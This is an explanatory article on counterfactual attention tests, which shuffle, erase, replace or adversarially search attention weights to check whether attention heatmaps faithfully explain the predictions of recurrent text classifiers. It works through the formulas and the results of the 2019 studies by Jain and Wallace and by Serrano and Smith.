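# Counterfactual attention tests: does moving attention to low-weight tokens change a model's prediction?

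## What does an attention heatmap claim, and how can the claim be tested?

A counterfactual attention test is an experiment on a trained neural network that processes text. Many such networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word of the input a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The experimenter replaces these weights with others, leaves the rest of the network alone and records how much the prediction changes. Attention heatmaps, which colour the words of a text by weight, are often presented as explanations of why the network answered as it did. Researchers devised the test to check these explanations.

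Attention was first developed for machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length vector, and they translated long sentences less well. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of those vectors for each word of the translation. Within two years attention had spread to classifiers, which decide, for example, whether a restaurant review is favourable. The debate over heatmaps that began in 2019 was mostly about such classifiers, which were small recurrent networks very different from today's large language models.

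### From tokens to a prediction

Suppose a classifier reads a film review and returns the probability that the review is positive. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. An encoder then turns these vectors into hidden states h₁, h₂ and so on, one vector per token, which attention later combines. In the models discussed here, the encoder is usually a recurrent network, which reads the text one token at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read so far. A bidirectional network also reads the text from end to start.

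Because of that memory, hₜ contains information about other tokens as well as token t. This mixing is called contextualisation. Bahdanau and colleagues describe each of their vectors as containing information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words around position t.

Attention comes next. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, give a clear version for classifiers. A small layer transforms each hidden state and compares it with a learned vector, the query, which they liken to a fixed question about which word is informative. The comparison yields one relevance score eₜ per token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

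αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Relevance scores of 2.08, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The number αₜ is the attention weight of token t, and all the weights over one input, for one query, form the attention distribution. To "attend to" a token means no more than to give it a large weight. The model then adds up the hidden states in these proportions,

c = Σₜ αₜhₜ

and passes c to an output layer. (Yang and colleagues do this twice, first over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences.) For a yes-or-no task the output layer can be very simple. It multiplies c by a vector of learned parameters θ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so that the predicted probability is σ(θ·c). Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, use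 essentially this formula to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital records, with a separate attention distribution for each of nearly nine thousand codes.

### What people took the weights to mean

A heatmap shades each word according to its attention weight αₜ, and it is natural to read the darkest words as the ones responsible for the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, pointed out that this was an assumption that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated.

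The interpretation of attention weights as importance comes from machine translation. Bahdanau and colleagues printed grids in which each row shows how much weight the English words received while the network produced one French word. French reverses the order of "European Economic Area", and the bright cells follow the reversal. They took such grids to show which source positions mattered more for each French word. A bilingual reader can at least compare the grid with independent knowledge of which word translates which. This check isn't available for a classifier, because its output is a single label that doesn't correspond to any particular place in the text.

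Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention an important way to explain neural models, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs", such as translation or summarisation. Jain and Wallace later quoted this without the qualification as the commonly held view in the field. That was probably a fair description, because by then researchers were using attention as an explanation well beyond translation. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, presented a model of patient records whose attention was supposed to identify the influential past visits and the significant clinical variables within them. They trained and tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients, and offered it as a way to combine a recurrent network's accuracy with the interpretability of traditional models.

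Yang and colleagues wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to a classifier's decision, and they printed restaurant reviews with "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible" highlighted in colour. They also reported that the weight on "good" clusters near zero in one-star reviews and rises with the rating, while "bad" shows the opposite trend. These trends suggest that the weights track sentiment in context, but they don't show whether the predicted rating depended on the weights. Another result in the same paper might have raised that question. A variant of the model that averaged the hidden states, with no learned attention weights, reached 67.0 per cent accuracy on the 2013 Yelp reviews, against 68.2 per cent for the full model.

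Researchers still read attention weights as explanations, despite the dispute over whether they should. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the weights as a direct indication of what is most important to the model, though it also reports the disagreement and urges caution. Heatmaps are also still used as explanations in medicine. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audited the maps that medical vision-language models (systems that take both images and text) produce for chest X-rays. Among other things, it tested whether covering a highlighted patch of the image changed the output. Every vision-language model in the audit failed at least one of three checks, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

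### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the confusion over heatmaps comes from treating a plausible explanation as a faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates the two qualities. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. A faithful heatmap therefore correctly shows what the output depended on. The paper illustrates why the distinction matters with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

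The evaluation by Mullenbach and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. For 100 predicted medical codes, they took the passage with the most attention and asked a physician whether it adequately explained the code. Three other methods also supplied passages, and the physician did not know which method had produced which. The physician rated 46 of the attention passages informative and 22 highly informative. One of the other methods picked the passage that best matched the wording of the code's official description, and the physician rated 48 of its passages informative and 20 highly informative.

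That rival method does not use the neural network, so its passages can reflect what the network's output depended on only by luck, yet the physician liked them about as well. The comparison favoured the rival somewhat, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases in which no words matched, about 12 per cent of the total. Ratings like these measure plausibility. They are useful if the aim is to help a clinician find the relevant line in a long record, but they are not evidence of faithfulness.

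Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not help either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking maps would accompany correct answers, even though the maps would not show how the model reached those answers.

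Researchers can treat the heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input were relevant and design stress tests for that claim, but no single test is conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, defines faithfulness much as Jacovi and Goldberg do and notes that researchers can only assess it through proxies, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. The proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

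### Had the model attended elsewhere, would it have answered differently?

Jain and Wallace proposed a proxy test based on the idea that if a model made its prediction because it attended to certain words, moving the attention to other words should change the prediction. The experimenter therefore replaces the attention weights the model computed with a different set, called a counterfactual attention distribution, and runs the output layer again on the same hidden states.

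Tools for manipulating attention weights existed before Jain and Wallace's work. *Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2017) presented an interface for adjusting a translation model's attention weights in real time. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) let users click on input words to give them more weight, then overwrote the original distribution and displayed the model's new output. In one example, a toy model that rewrites dates in a standard format splits its attention between two input symbols as it produces the last digits of the year, and the user shifts the weight onto one of them to see how the output responds. Both tools were debugging aids for examining one case at a time, while Jain and Wallace used the same operation to measure whether a model's attention weights explain its predictions.

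The arithmetic is easy to do by hand. With the simple output layer above, θ·c equals Σₜ αₜ(θ·hₜ), so each token contributes a single number sₜ = θ·hₜ, multiplied by its weight. This class score sₜ is different from the relevance score eₜ. The relevance score determines how much weight a token gets, and the class score determines what that weight does to the answer. The predicted probability is

σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ)

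Suppose a review has three tokens and the model gives them attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The experimenter changes these to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which moves most of the attention from the first token to the last. The results for two sets of class scores are below.

| Class scores | Weighted sum, original weights | Probability | Weighted sum, altered weights | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
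| 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.07 | 0.888 | 1.93 | 0.873 |
| 3, 0, −1 | 2.30 | 0.909 | −0.50 | 0.378 |

In the first case, the probability falls by 1.5 percentage points and the prediction stays positive. In the second, it falls by 53 points and the prediction changes to negative. The heatmap changes by the same amount in both cases, with 0.7 of the weight moving from the first token to the third. This changes the weighted sum by 0.7 × (s₃ − s₁), which is −0.14 in the first case and −2.8 in the second. A heatmap shows the weights but not the class scores, so a reader can't tell from the original map alone which case applies.

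Real systems show the same split. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared the attention weights in a detector of faked speech with the effect of intervening on what the model attended to. The two agreed fairly well under one test condition, with a correlation of 0.62, but under another the correlation was −0.28 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The maps were numerically stable under both conditions, which researchers in that field had usually taken as reassurance. The paper advises against calling a heatmap an explanation until an intervention has confirmed that the model depends on what it attends to.

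Jain and Wallace open their paper with a review that calls a film a waste of time. A bidirectional recurrent classifier gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heatmap highlights "waste", which seems to explain the prediction well. They then searched for a very different set of weights that would leave the output unchanged, and found one that highlights "was" and still gives 0.01. Even shuffling the original weights among the words at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

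They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the verdict, so highlighting either one is misleading. In the formula, a probability of 0.01 corresponds to a weighted sum of about −4.6. If "was" carries nearly all the weight in the second map, its hidden state must have a class score near −4.6 by itself, which is strongly negative for a word that expresses no opinion. The score probably comes from contextualisation, meaning that the hidden state at "was" also contains the negative opinion expressed by the surrounding words.

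Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object to the inference. They argue that attention scores provide *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and that finding a second one does not make the first false. Jain and Wallace themselves allow that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. For this review, though, the objection seems to be only a weak defense of the heatmap. "Waste" may well have been the word that made the hidden states negative, but the model could make the same prediction with its attention elsewhere, and the heatmap shows only the attention. One review, chosen as an illustration, cannot show how often this happens.

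## How are attention weights changed while the rest of the model stays fixed?

Every procedure for changing attention weights starts by running the trained model once, unmodified, to get the hidden states, the original weights α and the prediction ŷ. The experimenter then combines the same hidden states with new weights α̃ to get a second prediction ỹ. Since the encoder runs only once, trying a hundred alternatives takes little more computation than trying one.

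Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, write this operation as do(A = ã), a notation from causal inference for setting a variable to a chosen value. They subtract the prediction made with the changed weights from the original prediction and treat the difference as the direct effect of attention. They use this difference to train a system that recognises emotions in faces, but they change the weights in the same way as the researchers who test heatmaps.

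The procedures differ in how the experimenter picks α̃, and in what counts as a change.

### Measuring the change

Jain and Wallace compare the two predictions by their total variation distance (TVD), which is half the summed absolute difference between the two output distributions:

TVD(ŷ, ỹ) = ½ Σ_c |ŷ_c − ỹ_c|

The sum runs over the possible classes c. The TVD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With two classes, any probability that one class loses goes to the other, so the TVD is the size of the change in either class's probability. In the three-token example, the TVD is 0.015 with the first set of class scores and 0.53 with the second.

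For the distance between the two heatmaps they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each attention distribution with the average of the two, mₜ = (αₜ + α̃ₜ)/2:

JSD(α, α̃) = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ α̃ₜ ln(α̃ₜ/mₜ)

The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no token has weight in both. The example moves the weights from 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, so the averages are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. Both sums equal 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) = 0.31, so the JSD is 0.31 for both sets of class scores.

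The JSD does not depend on which words the tokens are. Moving 0.7 of the weight from "terrible" to "awful" gives the same value as moving it from "terrible" to "the", although few readers would say that moving it to "awful" changes the explanation.

Many experiments also count decision flips, which are changes in the class or word that the model ranks first. A decision can flip with a small TVD or stay the same with a large one. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 is a TVD of 0.40 without a flip, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is a flip with a TVD of only 0.02. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, record both flips and the JSD between the two output distributions. Their JSD therefore measures change in the prediction, whereas Jain and Wallace's measures change in the heatmap. Serrano and Smith warn that flips are probably too coarse a signal for tasks such as translation,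 where the model chooses among so many words that almost anything might change its first choice.

### Shuffling the weights

The permutation test is the simplest of Jain and Wallace's procedures. For each input:

1. Run the model once and store the hidden states, the weights and the prediction.
2. Reassign the weights to the tokens at random, leaving the hidden states untouched, and compute the new prediction.
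3. Record the TVD between the new prediction and the original one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 shuffles, and report the median TVD.

A shuffle keeps the same set of weights but reassigns them among the tokens, so if the model put 0.8 on one token, some token still has 0.8 afterwards. The test therefore measures how sensitive the prediction is, on average, to where the attention goes, with its concentration held constant. It is less informative for inputs whose weights were nearly equal, because shuffling those weights hardly changes anything. For this reason, Jain and Wallace plot the median change in prediction against the largest original weight.

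The median across shuffles also misses rare changes in the prediction. Most tokens in a long review are ordinary words, so most shuffles put the largest weight on one of them. If two tokens in a hundred would reverse the prediction when heavily weighted, the median will not show it.

Small changes to the shuffling procedure can considerably change what the test measures. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar accept only shuffles that move the largest weight off its original token, and count how often the output word stays the same. In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), they shuffle repeatedly and count the attention as passing if even one shuffle changes the output word, which is a lenient standard. This pass rate isn't comparable with a median over 100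 shuffles, even though the operation on the weights is the same.

### Searching for a distant alternative

Random shuffles may miss a set of weights that would have left the prediction unchanged, so Jain and Wallace also search for one directly. The result, which they call adversarial attention, is a set of weights that differs as much as possible from the original while changing the output by a TVD of at most ε. They set ε to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, because many tiny differences across the larger number of possible answers can add up to a sizeable TVD.

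The search looks for k alternatives α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ at once and tries to maximise

F = Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + (1 / (k(k−1))) Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to the limit on every alternative's TVD. The first term rewards distance from the original weights. The second rewards distance among the alternatives, so that the search doesn't return the same answer k times. It is the weaker of the two: it equals half the average JSD between pairs and so can never exceed about 0.35, while the first can reach 0.69 for each alternative.

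A hard limit is awkward for gradient-based optimisation, so in practice they replace it with a penalty and maximise

F − (500/k) Σᵢ max(0, TVDᵢ − ε)

where TVDᵢ is the change in prediction that the i-th alternative causes. (The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, but in an objective to be maximised the term has to be subtracted.) An alternative within the limit pays nothing. Beyond it the cost rises steeply: with k = 1, an excess of 0.0014 costs 0.7, more than the largest possible JSD. The optimiser is Adam, a standard gradient method for training neural networks. Here it adjusts the attention weights of one input and leaves the model's parameters alone.

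The penalty does not guarantee that TVD stays within ε, so a final check discards any alternative that exceeds it. The largest JSD among the remaining alternatives is the input's score, which Jain and Wallace call the ε-max JSD. A score near 0.69 means that the original and alternative heatmaps put almost all their weight on different tokens, while the prediction changes by no more than ε.

One success with this procedure proves that a very different heatmap can give the same prediction, but a failure does not rule one out, because the optimiser may have missed it. Simpler searches can also miss solutions. Moradi and colleagues try only a few fixed ways of changing the weights for each translated word, so they describe the share of words that stay unchanged as a lower bound.

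A successful search also doesn't show how typical the alternative attention weights are. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the search is too unconstrained, because it runs separately on each input and doesn't require one trained model to produce all the alternatives.

A related calculation runs in the opposite direction, from a small change in attention to the largest possible change in prediction. *CAR-MIL* (2026) analyses this problem for models that assign one label to a whole collection of items. For the three-token classifier the key quantity is easy to derive. Write z for the weighted sum Σₜ αₜsₜ, where sₜ is the class score of token t. A small increase in the relevance score eₜ, from which softmax computes the weight, changes z at the rate

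∂z/∂eₜ = αₜ(sₜ − z)

Because of the factor αₜ, a token with a tiny weight has almost no effect under small adjustments, even if its class score is far from z and giving it most of the attention would reverse the prediction. Testing the effect of a large shift therefore requires moving a large amount of attention to the token.

### Erasing a token's weight

Attention erasure removes a token from the weighted sum. Serrano and Smith run the classification layer twice, once with the original weights and once with the chosen weights set to zero and the others rescaled to add up to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the first is set to zero, the other two become 0.5 each.

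They rescale because the weighted sum would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training, and the model's response might then be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. With the first set of class scores (2.1, 2.0 and 1.9), erasing the first token and rescaling lowers the probability from 0.888 to 0.875. Without rescaling, the weighted sum drops from 2.07 to 0.39 and the probability to 0.596. Nearly all of that fall comes from the shrinkage, since the two remaining tokens favour the positive class almost as strongly as the erased one.

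Moradi and colleagues get the same result by setting the token's relevance score to minus infinity before softmax, which gives the token a weight of exactly zero and rescales the other weights automatically.

Erasure tests whether a prediction depends on giving weight to a particular hidden state. The effect of a single erasure is hard to judge on its own, so Serrano and Smith erase the most-attended item, then separately erase one chosen at random, and subtract the second effect from the first. If attention tracks importance, the difference should be positive. They intervene only on the last attention layer, so in models that attend first to words and then to sentences, the erased items are whole sentences.

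Erasing one item at a time can miss redundant evidence. If two sentences each suffice for the verdict, removing only one doesn't change it, so both look unnecessary. Serrano and Smith therefore also erase items cumulatively, starting with the largest weight and continuing down the ranking until the decision flips. The fraction erased by then indicates how concise the explanation is. Ideally they would compare it with the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional item, so they can't practically try them all. Instead, they compare it with the fraction required by three other rankings: a random order, an order by gradient (how strongly the model's top class probability responds to a small change in each weight), and an order by the product of gradient and weight. If another ranking repeatedly flips the decision with fewer removals,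 the attention weights did not identify the smallest set.

Once every item has been erased, Serrano and Smith replace the weighted sum with a vector of zeros. For some inputs, the model still gives its original answer even then. They exclude these inputs, so their flip fractions describe only inputs for which erasure eventually changes the answer.

While erasure tests whether a hidden state is necessary, the complementary procedure keeps only the most-attended token to test whether its hidden state is sufficient. Moradi and colleagues include this procedure but do not count the result as a counterfactual explanation, because the same token stays at the top of the heatmap.

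### Uniform and random weights

The experimenter can also discard the learned weights. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) replace them either with equal weights, 1/T for each of T tokens, or with random numbers between 0 and 1, each divided by their total. They apply both kinds of weights to an already trained model, and they also train models with such weights from the start. Only the first use is a counterfactual test of an existing model, because retraining lets the rest of the network adapt.

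Replacing the learned weights with equal ones measures what the learned weighting contributes compared with a plain average. On long inputs, random weights measure nearly the same thing if they are made by drawing numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their sum. With 100 tokens, the numbers add up to about 50, so the largest weight is only about 0.02, twice the average. Rašajski and colleagues apply softmax to random draws from a normal distribution, which makes the weights somewhat less even, so the largest of 100 would typically be around 0.07. Neither method is likely to put a weight of 0.8 on a single irrelevant word, whereas shuffling a distribution with one weight that large does so whenever that weight misses the relevant words. Random attention can therefore be a much gentler intervention than a permutation test, depending on how the experimenter draws the weights.

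Researchers working with images have added further replacements. *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (2021) compares random and uniform attention maps with reversed and shuffled ones. Reversing subtracts each value from the largest, so the most-attended location gets zero weight. Shuffling exchanges maps among the images in a batch, so each image gets a map that the model produced for a different image.

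### Moving the top weight to a chosen token

The remaining procedure tests one specific shift in attention. The experimenter swaps the weights of the top-weighted token and a chosen low-weight token, leaving the other weights unchanged. The three-token example swapped the weights of its first and third tokens this way.

In a German-English example from Moradi and colleagues, the model attends mostly to "verfügbar", the German word for "accessible", when it produces "accessible". They take all the attention away from "verfügbar" and give most of it to "alle" ("everyone"), and the model still produces "accessible". Changing the weights for one output word could affect all the words that follow, so they change the weights for one output word at a time and leave the rest of the translation as it was.

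A named shift gives the most concrete but also the narrowest result of any procedure. The German example tests only one destination, and moving attention to another word in the same sentence might have changed the output. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) uses a variant that changes one named weight without choosing a destination. It multiplies the weight between two positions in a language model by a factor such as 5.

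The procedures can give conflicting impressions of the same model. The table shows the results of applying each one to the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with the two earlier sets of class scores and a third set in which the first two tokens both strongly favour the positive class. The search uses one alternative and ε = 0.01, and the table gives its exact optimum.

| Procedure | Quantity | Scores 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | Scores 3, 0, −1 | Scores 3, 3, −1 |
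|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Median TVD | 0.007 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Adversarial search | Largest JSD | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Erasing the first token | TVD | 0.013 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Uniform weights | TVD | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Exchanging first and third weights | TVD | 0.015 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

All the procedures agree in the first two columns. The prediction barely depends on the weights in the first column but depends heavily on them in the second, where any alternative within the limit must leave at least 0.73 of the weight on the first token.

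In the third column, by contrast, two of every three shuffles leave the largest weight on one of the two equivalent tokens, so the median change is zero. The search also succeeds, by moving nearly all the weight to the second token. But moving the weight to the third token cuts the probability from 0.93 to 0.45 and flips the decision. Someone who ran only the shuffle and the search might miss this effect and conclude that attention is irrelevant here.

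### Why not simply delete the word?

Jain and Wallace also use an older and more obvious method as a separate measure of a word's importance. They delete each word in turn, run the whole model on the shortened text and record the TVD.

Deleting a word from the text changes more than the attention weights. It also changes the encoder's hidden states for the remaining words, and the attention layer then computes new weights from those states. Suppose a review contains "not good", and the hidden state at "good" has a class score of −3 because that state already reflects "not". Setting the attention weight on "not" to zero leaves this score unchanged, so the prediction can stay negative. Deleting "not" from the text may make the score at "good" positive and reverse the prediction. These results are consistent, because the prediction can depend on the word "not" without depending on the attention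 weight at its position.

Serrano and Smith intervene at the attention layer to separate its effects from those of the encoder. They acknowledge that this test sets a low standard for interpretability, since the hidden states may already have lost any simple connection to the original words. Passing it shows that a heatmap ranks the hidden states well, but readers usually interpret the heatmap as a ranking of the words.

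To compute their gradient measure, Jain and Wallace keep the attention weights at their original values and calculate how the prediction responds to small changes in each input word. These changes can alter the hidden states, which a counterfactual attention test holds fixed while changing the attention weights.

The choice between the two kinds of intervention still arises in current systems. *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a method that blocks a vision-language model's attention to the image after a certain point in the computation and leaves the prompt unchanged. The paper calls this a cleaner counterfactual than corrupting the input, and it is cleaner in that it changes less at once. But the model can still use any information it took from the image before that point, just as the hidden state at "good" still reflects the "not" beside it.

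## Does moving attention change the predictions of recurrent text classifiers?

Two independent studies in 2019 found that moving attention usually changed the predictions of recurrent text classifiers very little. Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights and searched for adversarial ones, while Serrano and Smith erased weights. Both studies also found inputs or models for which the weights mattered a good deal.

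### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace trained models on twelve datasets. Seven are for binary classification of a single text: sentences from film reviews (19 tokens on average), whole film reviews from IMDB (179), tweets that may report a drug's side effects (20), newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (115), news articles on business or world affairs (36), and two collections of hospital discharge summaries (about 2,000 tokens per summary). The other five pair the text with a question or a second sentence, and how much attention matters in those tasks is a separate question.

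Their main encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. For comparison, they also trained models with an "average" encoder, which passes each word's vector separately through a small layer. Its hidden states therefore contain no information about neighbouring words, although the model still learns attention weights over those states. The two encoders performed comparably on the classification tasks, so the simpler one is a realistic alternative.

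In the permutation test, predictions changed little for many inputs, including inputs whose largest attention weight was high. A heatmap is most tempting to read as an explanation when the largest weight is high, because it then singles out one or two words. Jain and Wallace present this result mainly as plots, with one distribution of median changes for each band of maximum weight, and give no overall average. The plots show that many inputs had small changes, but they don't give a precise share.

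The adversarial search gave a stronger result. For many inputs, it found attention weights whose JSD from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69, while the output changed by no more than the permitted 0.01. An appendix to Jain and Wallace's paper shows one example from each of eight datasets, with output changes between 0.001 and 0.006. In one example, a rave review that begins "fantastic movie one of the best film noir movies ever made", the alternative weights change the output by 0.004.

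The search was only slightly less successful when the original attention was concentrated on a single word. In every dataset there were inputs with a high maximum weight for which a very different heatmap gave practically the same output.

The clearest exception was predicting from a discharge summary whether the patient had a diagnosis code for diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only alternatives with a low JSD. When the model predicted no diabetes, the search succeeded easily. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, such as "diabetic", nearly determine the label by themselves, so the predicted probability drops when the model no longer attends to them. A negative record presumably has no such word, and moving attention from one uninformative word to another makes no difference.

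This exception is consistent with the arithmetic of the weighted sum, because a positive record resembles the three-token example with class scores of 3, 0 and −1, where nearly all the evidence is in one place. The exception also shows that the tests can detect dependence on attention when it exists, which makes the small changes elsewhere more credible. But only 319 of the 1,614 test records are positive, and Jain and Wallace describe the behaviour as "the exception rather than the rule".

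### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace also compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient (the output's response to a small change in the word) and the effect of deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

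For IMDB reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 with the LSTM and 0.65 with the averaging encoder in the May 2019 version, and about 0.44 and 0.67 in the conference version. In both versions, attention and gradients rank roughly 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order with the LSTM and a little over 80 per cent with the averaging encoder, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The gap between the encoders was much wider for the hockey and baseball posts, where the conference version reports correlations of 0.07 and 0.21 for the two classes with the LSTM, and 0.79 and 0.75 with the averaging encoder.

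The high figures for the averaging encoder are less impressive than they look because they partly follow from the model's structure. Each word affects only its own hidden state, so when the attention weights are held fixed, a word's gradient is its weight αₜ multiplied by how strongly its own class score responds to a change in that word. A word with a large weight therefore tends to have a large gradient. In the LSTM, changing a word can alter every hidden state, so its gradient adds up effects at many positions, each multiplied by that position's weight.

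Deletion has a similar link to attention in the averaging model. Removing a word leaves the other hidden states and relevance scores unchanged, so it is equivalent to setting the word's attention weight to zero and rescaling the rest. Attention's correlation with deletion was about 0.375 higher on average for this encoder than for the LSTM. The averaging model was bound to do well on this comparison, but the comparison is still useful because a reader of a heatmap wants this close connection between a word and its weight.

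The low τ values for the LSTM have other possible explanations. A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their more or less arbitrary ranking can lower τ even if the measures agree on the few words that matter. Jain and Wallace concede this, and also that agreement might be strong only among the top-ranked words. But they argue that noise doesn't explain everything, because irrelevant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, and those two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention.

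### Erasing the most-attended sentence or word

Serrano and Smith tested only how well the weights rank the hidden states, and they used larger datasets with more classes. Their models sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predict the ratings of reviews, with ten possible ratings for IMDB and five each for Amazon and Yelp. Some of the models are hierarchical attention networks, built like those of Yang and colleagues, and others are flat attention networks, which attend once, to all the words of the text. The recurrent versions of both process the text in both directions before the final attention layer.

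In the vast majority of cases, erasing the top-weighted item changed the output distribution more than erasing a random one. When the random item had the larger effect, the difference in effect was usually close to zero, and the two items usually had similar attention weights. So the attention ranking was roughly right, at least for the top-weighted item.

Even when the top item's attention weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, erasing the top item often changed the output hardly more than erasing the random one. The difference was clear only when a single item had almost all the attention.

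Decision flips show the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of test inputs in each category for the recurrent hierarchical networks, where the erased items are sentences.

| Dataset | Only erasing the top sentence flips the decision | Only erasing the random sentence does | Each erasure does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
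| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two erasures flips the decision, it is usually that of the top sentence, with ratios from about 3 to 1 (Amazon) to 9 to 1 (IMDB). But in 84 to 90 per cent of cases, neither erasure flips it. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these networks typically attend to ten sentences or fewer, so each erasure removes a fair part of the text. A plausible reason is that the remaining sentences repeat the relevant information, as when a question about sport mentions sport in several sentences.

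Erasing the most-attended sentence changed only 14.4 per cent of the recurrent hierarchical network's predictions of IMDB ratings. This is more surprising because there are ten possible ratings, so even a change from 8 to 9 counts as a flip. The network also predicts the exact rating only 50.3 per cent of the time, so one would expect many of its decisions to be close calls.

It is also worth asking how much credit attention deserves for beating a random choice. The output layer in these models is linear up to the final softmax, so the effect of an erasure is easy to calculate. If an item has attention weight α and class score s, and the weighted sum for that class is z, erasing the item and rescaling changes the sum by

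α(z − s) / (1 − α)

The factor α/(1 − α) is 0.67 for an item with a weight of 0.4 and 0.053 for an item with a weight of 0.05. If their class scores are equally far from z, erasing the first has nearly 13 times the effect of erasing the second. A heavily weighted item will therefore usually have the larger effect even if the model has learned nothing sensible about where to attend. The top item can have the smaller effect only if its class score is very close to z.

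This advantage is largest in the flat networks, where a randomly chosen word may have a weight of less than one per cent. In the recurrent flat network for IMDB, 14.5 per cent of decisions flipped only when the top word was erased, and 0.1 per cent flipped only when the random word was erased. Serrano and Smith call such a contrast unsurprising for the same reason. The share of decisions that neither erasure flipped is again more informative, at between 85 and 92 per cent across the four datasets.

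### Erasing down the ranking

When Serrano and Smith erased items cumulatively until the decision flipped, the attention ranking often did better than a random order but clearly worse than the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking on more than half of the test inputs. In all 16, the inputs where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

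The reason becomes clearer from the formula for this gradient, which concerns a change in an item's attention weight and not, like that of Jain and Wallace, a change in a word. Write pₖ for the probability of the winning class k, and s꜀ₜ for the score of item t for class c. Since the output layer is linear before the softmax,

∂pₖ/∂αₜ = pₖ (sₖₜ − Σ꜀ p꜀s꜀ₜ)

The part in brackets is the item's score for the winning class minus its probability-weighted average score over all classes. The gradient ranking thus orders items by how strongly they support the winning class. An attention weight doesn't contain this information, because it can be large whether an item supports the decision, opposes it, or does neither.

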